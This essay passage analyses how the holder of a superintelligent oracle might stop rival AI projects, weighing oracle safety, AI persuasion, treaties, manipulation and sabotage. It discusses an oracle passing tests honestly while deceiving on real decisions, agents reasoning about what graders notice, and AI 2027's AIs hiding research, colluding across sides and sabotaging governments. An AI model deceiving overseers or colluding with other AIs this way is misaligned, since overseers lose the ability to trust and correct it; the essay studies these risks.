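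Someone might still find a theorem that would help to stop rivals. For example, a proof could establish that the software controlling a computer chip will always block an unlicensed training run. Anyone enforcing a limit on AI training could use this proof without having to trust the oracle. But the proof would apply to a mathematical description of the chip. It wouldn't show that the factory built the chip to match, or that a rival would agree to use it. A halt depends on many such facts about people and physical objects, which no proof checker can settle.

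### Danger in the plan itself

Some researchers think it hardly matters whether an AI acts or only gives advice, because the danger comes from searching for powerful plans. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* is Raemon's partly fictionalised account of a conversation about this with John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher. Wentworth asks Raemon to imagine every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most of the plans fail. Most of those that work involve acquiring resources and power, because these help with almost any difficult task. And most ways of acquiring power are bad for people, since human values are complicated and a plan won't respect them by chance.

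Wentworth thinks it isn't enough to ask the oracle for a hundred plans and reject the bad ones. There are so many possible plans that the hundred might not include one that both works and is safe. Someone has to aim the search at good plans first, and that is as hard for an oracle as for an AI that acts.

Ngo replied by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, such as beating a grandmaster at chess, founding a billion-dollar company, taking over the United States and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for each task, but it is wrong about chess, because chess programs search for powerful plans and are safe. So the argument must depend on some level of difficulty at which the search becomes dangerous, and Wentworth doesn't say where that level is or why curing cancer is above it.

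Another commenter suggested that chess is safe because the program can output only chess moves. An oracle that could give any advice that made victory more likely might tell the player to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went, because the grandmaster had an affair there and would take the hint. Safety therefore depends on the form of the question as well as the difficulty of the task, which favours asking for a choice from a fixed list of options over asking for an open plan.

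Wentworth's argument also has a problem that Ngo's substitution doesn't directly address. The share of bad plans among all possible plans doesn't determine how often a trained system will propose them. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but language models mostly write sentences. If training can teach an oracle to write in English, it might also teach it to propose the kind of plans that decent people would. Wentworth's supporters can answer that people recognize gibberish, but may fail to notice that a plan is subtly harmful and so reward the oracle for it.

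Stopping rival AI projects is a particularly awkward task to ask for safely because it involves governments, companies and people who will resist, unlike chess and pure mathematics, which are isolated from the rest of the world. It is much more like taking over the United States than playing chess. The AI's holder is also asking for some power over others, so they can't simply reject every plan that acquires it.

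### Plans for opponents who react

Another objection is that a single answer couldn't be enough. One commenter on Raemon's dialogue pointed out that an oracle can't write out a complete plan for a game of chess before the first move, because the number of possible replies grows too quickly. It would have to see each new position. The same applies to scientific research, where the next experiment depends on the results of the last one, and to a struggle with rivals who change their behaviour.

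According to this commenter, an oracle facing such a problem can do only four things. It can say that it found no plan, or it can run out of time and memory. It can propose that people build another AI to manage events as they unfold, but then they have to make that AI safe. Or it can ask for constant updates and reply with one short instruction after another, whose purpose people may not understand. In that last case, the oracle would be running the operation through people, and calling it an oracle would give them false comfort.

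Other readers tested this by asking whether a superintelligence could write a book that would let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion. The book could list lines of play that leave him only one sensible reply at each turn. But even if he made the expected reply 98% of the time, he would have only about a 45% chance of doing so for 40 moves in a row. The beginner would also have to memorize all the lines. One reader suggested that a perfect book might instead teach a hundred new concepts that make good moves easy to see. Nobody has tried very hard to write such a book, so it is hard to say how much it could achieve.

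The argument leaves out the people who carry out the plan. A human negotiator can respond to surprises, so a plan can include an instruction such as "find out what the other side fears and offer to remove it" without listing every possible conversation. People already carry out treaties and business strategies in this way. But the plan's success then depends on human judgement at important moments. Some plans also leave opponents little time to react. A surprise attack on several data centres might succeed before the rivals respond, so a holder worried about changing circumstances may prefer force. That would be dangerous, because the holder couldn't correct a mistake halfway through.

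### Understanding without goals

Ngo's more general reply to these worries is that a system could understand far more than people do while being much less goal-directed. In the 2021 conversation, he argued that humans want power largely because their ancestors had to survive in a harsh environment and compete for status. Evolution hardly selected them for doing science. Training an AI to answer scientific questions would instead select heavily for science and hardly for survival or status. The AI might therefore surpass human scientists while it was still quite bad at taking over the world, and people could ask it for help during that period.

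In his comments on Raemon's dialogue, he predicts only that, compared with humans, the system could be much better at science than at seizing power. He doesn't claim that it would be narrow or stupid. He also stresses that he means the first AI that can do a given task. An extremely powerful AI might be dangerous even when playing chess, but we can infer little from that about the first AI good enough to be useful.

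Yudkowsky replied that an AI that learns to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, even if it has never seen one, because the skill is the same. He thinks the skills needed to solve hard scientific problems and to get one's way in the world are similarly close. A scientist has to form theories about reality and choose experiments for what they will reveal, which already means planning to bring about results. Humans evolved to do things like chip stone tools and outwit each other, and the same abilities later turned out to be enough to work out nuclear physics and build nuclear power stations.

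Ngo then proposed a system that makes plans only for hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky agreed that this might be noticeably less dangerous if someone could build it. But anyone could get plans for the real world by describing it to the system as a hypothetical. Ngo also suggested training a system to spend 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system that designed microscopic machines and spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators would be lethal.

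Neither Yudkowsky nor Ngo had a way to measure how closely the two abilities are linked. Yudkowsky repeatedly said he found his idea hard to convey, and his account doesn't give a clear threshold at which an AI becomes dangerous. Ngo found it suspicious that the tasks beyond Yudkowsky's line were ones that Einstein could do but most people can't. If the line falls within the range of human ability, it needs a better explanation than that hard tasks require goals.

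Ngo's case depended partly on GPT-3, a 2020 language model that could reason a little but lost track of what it was doing over longer periods. He said he would be much less optimistic if developers had needed to train models on complex tasks in simulated environments before they could reason. Language models did learn to reason without this, so part of his evidence still holds. But developers have since trained the leading systems to pursue goals over long periods, because customers will pay for it. Even if understanding and goal-seeking can be separated, someone would have to choose to separate them while ahead of competitors who didn't.

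A safe oracle seems more plausible on Ngo's view than on Yudkowsky's, but stopping rival projects takes more than a safe oracle. Explaining a disease may require only understanding, whereas outmanoeuvring a foreign government requires a detailed model of how its leaders will respond to pressure, which is close to the ability that Ngo hopes the oracle will lack. Answering narrow questions about the rivals' technical progress would depend less on that ability than devising a strategy against them.

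### How persuasive the answer might be

The oracle may be very good at convincing the people who read and check its answer. The best evidence so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems competed against human persuaders.

In the main experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. A control group talked to an AI about a non-political topic. Relative to the control group, ordinary members of the public moved participants' opinions by 4.7 points and elite debaters moved them by 8.3. The AI moved them 4.6 points more than the elite debaters did.

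All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues later gave 43 of them two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Those 43 improved by only one point, which could have been chance, and still finished 4.1 points behind the AI.

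The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers limited its replies to roughly human length and speed. It normally sent 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters sent 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Its advantage apparently came from how much information it could supply.

The holder could limit the oracle to short written answers, delay each answer and have several people read it separately. But short answers may leave out details that the readers need to check the plan. A fifty-page plan is easier to check because it gives more detail, but it is also more likely to overwhelm the readers.

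In the experiments, the AI moved opinion by an average of roughly 13 points on a 100-point scale, which is a lot for a short conversation but far from being able to talk anyone into anything. The participants were members of the public with no particular reason to resist, whereas the holder's reviewers could spend weeks looking for flaws. But knowing more about the issue helped participants only modestly. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among those who knew relatively little and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

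The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, whereas an honest oracle would have no such instruction. The results matter most if the oracle has learned to seek approval without the holder realising. The holder's reviewers would then face a system at least as persuasive as the one that beat the debaters, on a subject where they can't easily look up the right answer.

### What a track record can establish

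The holder could test the oracle's predictions instead of relying on arguments. Forecasting tournaments do this for people and AI systems. Entrants give probabilities for events such as elections or price changes, and the organisers score them once the results are known. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25.

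A low average score over hundreds of questions is good evidence that a forecaster is skilled at questions of that kind, but much weaker evidence that it can predict how a halt to AI projects would turn out. Tournament questions usually concern events that have many precedents and are settled within months, but nobody has ever stopped every advanced AI project in the world. An oracle could be excellent at forecasting elections and still misjudge how a nuclear power would respond to an ultimatum.

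A record is even less informative about honesty. Suppose the oracle gives a deliberately misleading answer to one question in a thousand, chosen at random. A test of 500 questions would miss every such answer about 61% of the time. The holder would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and would still have to recognise the answer as misleading. An oracle that wanted to deceive its owners would answer all the test questions honestly and mislead them only on a question that mattered, rather than choosing at random. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already learned to think about what their grader would notice, so a superintelligent oracle could probably tell a test from a real decision.

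Forecasts are more useful when they are part of the plan. The holder could ask the oracle for a ten-step plan, with a prediction for each step that can be checked within a few weeks. If the oracle gives each step a 90% chance of going as predicted, and the steps are independent, the chance that all ten go as predicted is about 35%. One or two failures would therefore not be surprising. But if three of the first four predictions fail, the holder should stop, because that many failures would have less than a 0.4% chance of happening if the oracle's probabilities were right.

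This only works if the holder can stop partway without having done serious harm. That is usually possible in negotiations, since the holder can make a different offer next month if a government rejects the first. It isn't possible in a simultaneous attack on every rival data centre, because by the time the holder learns that the oracle was wrong about the first target, it has already hit the rest.

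## Stopping rivals by persuasion and agreement

A holder that negotiates can try several approaches at once. It could show rivals evidence of the danger, share its safety methods, merge with rivals or pay them to stop, and help governments write a treaty that inspectors can verify. If these methods work before the holder loses its lead, the premise that no gentler course works in time is false, and the holder has no case for harsher measures.

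### Many acts instead of one

Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, agrees with Yudkowsky that humanity needs a large change of course, but objects to relying on a single company, person or AI to make the whole change. He proposes a pivotal process instead, which reaches the same result through many acts by many people and institutions.

His example is an "AI immune system", which combines a much more secure internet with a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. Building it would be a pivotal act if one company did so and imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies designed the devices, installed them in different places and secured their own networks.

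Critch thinks a pivotal process is safer than a pivotal act because the world changes piece by piece rather than all at once. He also thinks it is easier. A company that plans to burn everyone else's GPUs frightens its competitors, who then rush to carry out their own pivotal act first. It also has to hire people who are willing to break into other companies and ignore borders, and its chief executive would have to worry that one of them might leave with a thumb drive and use an AI against the company. Critch thinks a pivotal process is the better goal, but he doesn't predict that humanity will manage one.

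If the AI's holder negotiates while keeping a plan for sabotage in reserve, a rival that learns of the plan will probably treat every offer as a trick.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounds mild only because it is vague. He asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against a country that refused. He had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are. Other readers pointed out that the system would sometimes fire by mistake, and that firing from the United States at a suspected AI in China would look like an attack. One also suspected that any system able to recognise a rogue AI would be so complicated that it could be hacked.

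These criticisms weaken the example more than the general idea. If forty states each switch on devices in their own territory under their own laws, no state has attacked another. The problem arises when another state has a large data centre and refuses to take part.

The main difficulty with Critch's approach is coordination, which an oracle could make easier. The holder could ask how to divide a plan among institutions so that each has its own reasons to carry out its part. But if thirty institutions unknowingly follow instructions from the same oracle, their actions are much closer to one act than to thirty separate ones.

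### Karnofsky's leading developer

In *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) works through a similar situation. He imagines a company called Magma that expects to build transformative AI within a year, and has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to do so. He also imagines an international agency that tracks AI projects and presses dangerous ones to change or shut down. The agency could be anything from a private nonprofit to a body set up by treaty.

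Before Magma has a powerful AI it can trust, it should protect its systems from theft, make deals with other companies and publish evidence about the danger. Once it has one, it can distribute AI products that find and repair security flaws or watch for signs of rogue systems. It can also sell other AI services good enough to make it hard for careless developers to earn money. The agency might restrict such products to states that let it inspect their AI projects. Magma could also build AI advisers to suggest terms on which companies might collaborate or merge.

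Most of this plan doesn't require rivals to stop. Karnofsky hopes that careful developers can keep their systems ahead in ability and resources, so that a dangerous system arriving later can't do much damage. This would fail if attacking were so much easier than defending that a few dangerous systems could cause a catastrophe in a world full of safe ones. In that case, Karnofsky thinks the agency might have to ask governments to suppress dangerous projects by any means necessary.

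He assumes that Magma and the agency both have good intentions and trust each other, and admits that this is a rosy picture. His plan also relies on AI systems that do work in the world. The holder of an oracle would get only designs, and its engineers would have to build the products while its lead shrank. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a later plan for the same imaginary company, lists two relevant possible outcomes: a coordinated pause of more than about four months, and Magma willingly letting others overtake it.

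### Evidence and safety methods

Someone who doesn't believe that AI is dangerous has little reason to stop building it, so the holder might start with evidence of the danger. Frightening events have helped produce agreements before. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* cites the Cuban Missile Crisis and large nuclear tests, which pushed governments towards the Partial Test Ban Treaty. It suggests that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, may have helped put AI safety back on the public US-China agenda in 2026, about two years after the countries' first official talks on AI.

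Without waiting for a crisis, a holder could ask the oracle to design an experiment that a rival can run on its own model in a week. The experiment could show, for instance, whether the model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching. The rival's engineers wouldn't have to trust the oracle, because they could see the result for themselves. Only a few people would have to agree to run the test, so the holder could know within weeks whether it had changed anyone's mind. If the rival confirmed the result and carried on as before, more evidence of the same kind probably wouldn't help.

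Evidence that advanced AI is dangerous also shows that it is powerful. Karnofsky warns that a government may react to a badly handled approach by deciding to deploy the most advanced AI it can before its rivals do. The holder would also reveal something about its own abilities by producing such a good experiment.

Evidence can also come too late. In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, American diplomats tell China that its superintelligent AI is probably not loyal to it. They offer to prove this if China hands over the model, but China suspects a trick, so they offer tests that China can run in its own data centres. China has older AIs build and run the tests, and its model passes. The Americans suggest that the model sabotaged the tests, since it may already control security at the data centres. By that stage no result could convince both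 sides. A holder should therefore show its evidence while its rivals still have tools they trust for checking it.

A rival gives up less by adopting shared safety methods, because it doesn't have to slow down. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, suggests sharing, even with adversaries, techniques that improve safety much more than capability. Its hypothetical example is a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. An oracle could search for methods with a better ratio, and for ones so cheap that even a company that hardly believes in the danger would use them.

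Karnofsky thinks cheap measures can achieve a lot. While he worked at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker funded campaigners who asked food companies to promise to use only cage-free eggs. In an interview with Wiblin, he said that companies often gave in after a handful of protesters turned up, because the change cost them little and bad publicity cost more. He estimated that companies had kept perhaps half of these promises or more. He still considers the campaign one of the programme's greatest successes, although it didn't end factory farming.

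The holder could publish a safety method in a day, but a rival might be unable to use it until its next training run, which could be months away. A rival could also falsely claim to have adopted the method, which would be hard to detect. Worse, the method might make the rival's AI more reliable and so more profitable, which would help the rival expand faster. So sharing safety methods can reduce the danger from rivals, but it can't stop their projects.

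### Paying and merging

A company could agree to stop if it would earn more by stopping than by competing. Karnofsky suggests deals ranging from limited collaboration to full mergers. Rivals could own shares in the leading company, which would let them profit from its success and give them less reason to race against it. He expects such deals to become easier once one company is clearly likely to win, because the companies now disagree about who is ahead.

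A safe superintelligent oracle would settle much of that disagreement. It could also estimate the lowest price each rival would accept and find terms that bankers would miss. The holder would need the agreement of the rival's directors and shareholders, and probably of competition regulators. A simple exchange of shares might take months. If key researchers resigned during the talks and started a new company, buying the old one would not stop their work.

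Buying rivals' agreement could be enormously expensive. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to sell shares to the public. But the AI's holder would have a great deal to offer. A reader of Karnofsky's 2022 post argued that companies race mostly for psychological reasons, and that none has a clear idea of what it would do with vast power. If so, incentives that are tiny compared with the resources of the future might change their behaviour.

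Payments can also create new rivals. If the holder pays every project that comes close to superintelligence, investors have a good reason to fund more of them. The holder would need more than money to stop newcomers.

*AI 2027* describes a merger of this kind, though one partly forced by the government. The American president uses emergency economic powers to close the AI projects of the five companies behind the leader and sell the leader most of their computing power. The heads of these companies cooperate because they get positions in the new organisation. The leader's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 per cent. The merger removes five domestic rivals in about a month, but the Chinese project continues and the people running it become more afraid.

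States are harder to buy than companies, but they accept compensation. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a proposed treaty, describes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as partly a bargain, in which most countries give up nuclear weapons and keep the right to nuclear power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) discusses a similar idea for AI, "chips for safety", in which the United States would relax its export controls on advanced AI chips in return for Chinese action on safety. But China could use the same chips to train a dangerous system. A holder could offer medicines or cheap energy instead, if its oracle can design them.

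### A treaty that inspectors can verify

A treaty could cover every company in the countries that sign it, including companies that don't exist yet. It might ban certain kinds of research or set a compute cap, a legal limit on the computation used to train or run an AI system. At a minimum, the United States and China would have to agree, and eventually so would any other country where a rival could build a large data centre.

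Treaties usually take far longer than the holder has. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which sets out a possible agreement on superintelligence, gives the example of START, the nuclear arms reduction treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991 after nine years of negotiations. A holder with a six-month lead would need to reach agreement about eighteen times as fast.

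An oracle could speed up parts of the negotiation. It could draft the text, predict which clauses each government would reject, and look for ways a country could cheat before inspections begin. It could also tell each side what the other really cares about. At the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted to lift the export controls. A good adviser might have predicted this mismatch, but better preparation wouldn't have made the two governments want the same thing.

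Verification may need less new technology than people expect. Choussat and Khoja argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Audits would save the time needed to invent and install special hardware, but they would be weaker against a project hidden from the auditors.

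Politics could still delay or defeat a well-designed treaty. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, which tests one proposal against the incentives of Chinese politics, criticizes the proposal for mostly leaving out the messy problem of enforcement. The oracle could predict how provincial officials would respond to the treaty, but someone in Beijing would still have to discipline them. The oracle's holder could watch for early signs of failure, such as a government that accepts the principle but keeps postponing the first inspection.

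### The deal in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has two endings. In the "slowdown" ending, superhuman advisers help to produce a treaty, and the story describes each step, including the ones that fail. China's first attempts to negotiate fail because American officials prefer to extend their lead. The leading American company, OpenBrain, then catches its AI hiding research from staff. It shuts the system down and builds a safer one, but loses its lead over its Chinese competitor, DeepCent, in the process.

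In December 2027 the two governments consider a pause, a joint research project and an international inspection agency. Both have already been working on the technology to enforce an agreement. They do nothing, because neither wants to appear to give in and neither is convinced that the technology can stop the other from cheating.

Two months later, OpenBrain has an AI called Safer-3 that gives superhuman advice. When American leaders ask it for a way forward, it lists three strategies. They could hold back and let China overtake them, race until they can crush China, or make a deal that gives both sides most of what they want. Safer-3 has done what an oracle should do, but the president prefers winning to making a deal and chooses to race.

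The deal comes in July 2028, after both countries have superintelligence. The Chinese AI secretly offers to betray its government to the American AI, Safer-4, in return for a share of space's resources. The two AIs then write a decoy treaty that gives both governments nearly everything they want. To enforce it, they design a third AI that follows the treaty over any later order, and chips that can run only that AI.

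Both countries replace their old chips gradually and at the same rate, so neither gains an advantage by backing out halfway. They don't have to find every old chip, because once most of the chips in each country run the new AI, a government that wanted to break the treaty would first have to defeat that AI.

Gradually replacing the chips lets two governments cooperate without trusting each other, so it is a good example of what an oracle might contribute. But it isn't a good precedent for agreement by consent, because Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House while China's leaders hear only about the decoy. In 2030, their AI systems sabotage their attempt to suppress protests, and a drone-assisted coup removes them from power. Safer-4 also negotiates on its own, so it is not an oracle.

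Kokotajlo and colleagues present the story as a forecast rather than a recommendation. In 2026 they published their recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China would agree to a verified ban on intelligence explosions, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, and superintelligence would arrive only in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for a deal between all the major powers. Under this plan, people would make the agreement years before anyone has a superintelligence to advise them. If that order is right, a company that waits until it has an oracle will have missed the best time to negotiate.

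### What people tried in 2026

Companies and governments tried several times in 2026, without the help of a superintelligent adviser, to agree on the pace of AI development. On 28 July, two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

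The letter was not binding. Its signatories asked for the means to control the pace, a weaker request than asking anyone to slow down. IFP, an American think tank, points out that even "paced" automation of AI research might improve AI much faster than it is improving today.

Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He proposed three steps, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Outside evaluators would get the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits, and governments would then extend the arrangement internationally, including to authoritarian states.

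Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Both companies would voluntarily allow outside scrutiny, but they agreed no limit on the speed of development. Elon Musk wrote only that "Dario is right". Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed in the right direction but the details still needed work.

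Amodei wanted exemptions from competition law so that companies could coordinate, whereas Altman said they could start without exemptions or new laws. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports both positions and adds that the investor David Sacks and others questioned Amodei's motives. Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei, its chief executive, wanted to slow down. The holder of an oracle would face much stronger suspicion of this kind.

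Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. As NDTV Profit reported, the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". The companies agreed to supervise themselves better, but the accord doesn't require them to stop or delay any project.

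The United States and China also resumed talks. Before they met, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, advised them to share their worries about losing control of AI but warned against expecting a treaty. Axios and Reuters reported that after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. As of early October, neither country had agreed to limit its AI development.

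These events show that evidence can quickly produce statements. Only nine weeks separated the employees' letter from the White House accord, well within a six-month lead. Binding limits were harder to get, mainly because Trump wanted to win and Chinese commentators saw the plan as a way to make China lose. An oracle could have helped write better proposals, but it could have overcome this obstacle only by changing what the two governments believed or what they stood to gain.

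### Rivals who want to race

Karnofsky had already made a more general version of this objection. In his interview with Wiblin, recorded in July 2025, he said he thinks many AI companies don't believe in the risks or don't care about them, and he rejected the common view that they would all like to slow down but feel forced to keep up with each other. If Anthropic dropped out, he said, its competitors would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and could hire people who wanted to be at the frontier. He expects progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his worries left the industry.

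Karnofsky has a personal stake in this question. He discloses that he works at Anthropic and is married to its president, and his argument helps to justify Anthropic's decision to keep competing. Since he made the argument, the heads of several competing companies have publicly supported slower progress. But they have given up little by doing so thus far, so their support doesn't show that they would accept a real limit.

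A small calculation shows when he would be right. Suppose that a rival values winning the race at 100 points, a catastrophe at −100, and its place in a negotiated slowdown at 40. It faces one equal competitor, and it puts the chance that their race ends in catastrophe at q. Racing is then worth:

50(1 − q) − 100q = 50 − 150q

A rival that puts q at 10% expects 35 points from racing and prefers the slowdown, so it faces the usual coordination problem. A rival that puts q at 2% expects 47 points and prefers to race, even if it is certain that everyone else would keep an agreement. It would join only if evidence raised its estimate above about 7%, or if somebody offered it more than 7 points in compensation. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why evidence or payment has to come before treaty design for some rivals.

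### Better coordination and the need for enforcement

The holder could also go beyond a treaty text and ask the oracle to design new ways for people, companies and governments to make agreements. Some people hope that advanced AI will do this and so let humanity escape the race without anyone seizing control. One existing arrangement is the assurance contract, a promise that takes effect only when enough others have made it. If ten developers each promise to pause once all ten have signed, none has to risk going first. Karnofsky mentions that states could also give each other access to features in AI chips that reveal how the chips are being used or even shut them down. An oracle might find combinations of such arrangements that nobody has thought of.

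This would help rivals that already want a deal. One objection is that any system of government eventually needs police and some form of defence, because somebody will break the rules.

The same calculation shows how much enforcement matters. The rival that puts q at 10% prefers the slowdown, but if it signs and then races in secret while its competitor keeps the agreement, it will almost certainly win unless there is a catastrophe. If the risk of catastrophe is still 10%, cheating is worth 80 points, twice as much as keeping the agreement. If getting caught only restarts the open race, inspectors must catch cheats at least 89% of the time to make keeping the agreement the better choice. If a cheat that is caught also loses 30 points, perhaps because suppliers stop selling it chips, a detection rate of about 53% is enough.

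An oracle could improve the inspections and suggest penalties, but people would have to impose the penalties. A government can penalize companies in its own territory under ordinary law, which is one reason to prefer a treaty to a private pact. If a state refuses to sign, the members can withhold trade or technology from it. If that isn't enough, they must either leave the state outside the agreement or use force, in which case the halt would no longer depend on consent alone.

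### When persuasion stops being consent

A rival that willingly signs an agreement may still not have consented to it. Consent normally requires that people know what they are agreeing to, that they can refuse without the other side punishing them, and that they decide by their own judgement. Lies undermine the first condition and threats undermine the second, but a superintelligent adviser could undermine the third without lying.

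Suppose the holder wants a rival's chief executive to stop training her largest model. The oracle predicts that she will agree if her own engineers repeat an experiment and explain the result to her. She would then be responding to a good reason for stopping. But suppose the oracle also predicts that she will agree if the holder's envoy visits late at night after a failed product launch, praises her old mentor and mentions that a competitor she despises has refused. Even if everything the envoy told her were true, she would be responding mainly to exhaustion, flattery and spite.

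One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the method would still work if the holder described it to her beforehand. The experiment would still work, and the late visit probably wouldn't. Another is to ask whether the oracle could have used the same method to make her agree to something bad for her. If it could, her signature is very weak evidence that the deal is acceptable to her.

Ordinary negotiators also choose their moment and flatter people, so there is no sharp line between negotiation and manipulation. But their opponents are usually protected by having similar skill and knowing the same tricks, and nobody has that protection against an oracle. Persuasion can also be powerful without tricks. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI apparently beat the debaters because it supplied more information. A thousand pages of arguments in a week might overwhelm a rival,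 even if every page is accurate.

The holder could make its rivals' consent more genuine in several ways. It could use the oracle to find evidence and draft terms, but not to plan how to approach particular people. It could publish the questions it asks about the negotiations, and ask for the best case against signing as well as the case for it. It could also give rivals time to reflect and access to the same oracle. In *AI 2027*, the committee that controls the American AI gives both main political parties equal access to the AI's campaign advice, partly out of principle and partly because committee members fear being exposed if they don't.

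Each of these safeguards takes time or reduces the holder's bargaining power. Equal access to the oracle also doesn't help a rival that thinks the oracle is lying. The holder may be tempted to drop the safeguards as its lead runs out, just when its rivals most need them.

A holder that expects a catastrophe within months might reply that manipulating a few executives is much better than bombing their data centres. That may well be true, since manipulation kills nobody. But the holder would then have to defend manipulation the way it would defend sabotage, as something it does to rivals against their will, and it couldn't cite their signatures as permission. The halt would also be less reliable, because a government that discovers how the holder obtained its signature will probably feel free to withdraw from the agreement.

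## Stopping rivals by force or sabotage

If a rival refuses every offer, the holder can ask the oracle how to stop it against its will. In 2022 Critch sorted the methods into four kinds. An organisation could break into its rivals' computers and destroy their data, send machines to wreck their hardware without directly hurting anyone, or flood the media with campaigns to get them shut down by legal means. It could also demonstrate that it has powers like these and tell its rivals to stop "or else". Critch calls all four forcible because they violate property rights or the norms of public communication, or threaten to.

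Destroying a rival's chips forces it to buy or make new ones, whereas it may have copies of any data it loses. Wrecking the hardware can also unintentionally kill people, since data centres have staff and hospitals may depend on the same machines. A media campaign works only where public opinion can influence the government, and one of Critch's readers doubted that an American campaign could close a state-backed project in China. A threat does no damage if the rival gives in, but the holder has to reveal what it can do, and the rival's government may send police or missiles before the holder can act.

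### "Melt all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act belongs to the second kind. In the 2021 conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, he described self-replicating microscopic machines that spread through the open air, melt every GPU in the world and do nothing else. The example illustrated the scale and political unacceptability of the real act, but he could truthfully tell anyone outraged by it, "I don't actually plan on doing that."

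He didn't plan to do it, partly for technical reasons. The machines would have to work everywhere on Earth, recognise the right objects and leave everything else alone, so the AI that designed them would have to get an enormous number of details right. He had a different act in mind that he thought would be easier to do safely, but he didn't name it because it was just as unacceptable politically. In *AGI Ruin* he uses the GPU example to test proposals for making AI safe, asking how each would apply to a system that could shut down all the world's GPUs. He finds that many clever-sounding proposals either produce a system too weak to do that or offer no easy way to make a strong one safe.

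This is a fair test of a safety proposal but poor evidence that a workable act exists. Yudkowsky won't name the act, so readers have to take his word that it would be easier. One reader also worried that someone who kept hearing the phrase might try it with an AI that was neither safe nor powerful enough.

Ngo suggested the gentler act of having an AI work out, faster than people can, how to make AI safe. Yudkowsky thought this would be more dangerous than having an AI design tiny machines, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. If he is right, negotiation could be a more dangerous use of an oracle than some forms of sabotage, even though most people would prefer it. An oracle needs a detailed understanding of people to help with negotiation, whereas those forms of sabotage need mainly physics and engineering.

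The holder's staff would also have to build whatever the oracle designed. Another of Critch's readers argued that intelligence does little to shorten this stage, because new factories and supply chains take time to set up no matter who designs them. Construction could take up all of a six-month lead.

The holder of the AI could not practise either, since people would notice the first failed attempt. If there were ten rival projects and the holder had a 95% chance of disabling each one, independently of the others, it would have only about a 60% chance of disabling all ten. The staff of any surviving project would know they were under attack, and their government would probably protect them.

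### What the intention does to an organisation

Critch's main objection is about the years before any attack. He asks readers to imagine an institution that exists to build AGI and then use it to shut down every other AGI project by force.

Such an institution would have to hire people who accept hostility towards the rest of the world. Other organisations would notice the hostility and stop cooperating. As the team grew, its members would no longer all know each other, and a new recruit with ordinary opinions could look like an outsider who might betray the plan. If the team got a powerful AI, its members would feel pressure to justify the years of work by using it quickly, before a competitor could stop them or prepare a defence. Critch thinks this pressure would make it hard to stop them from acting rashly and increasing the danger.

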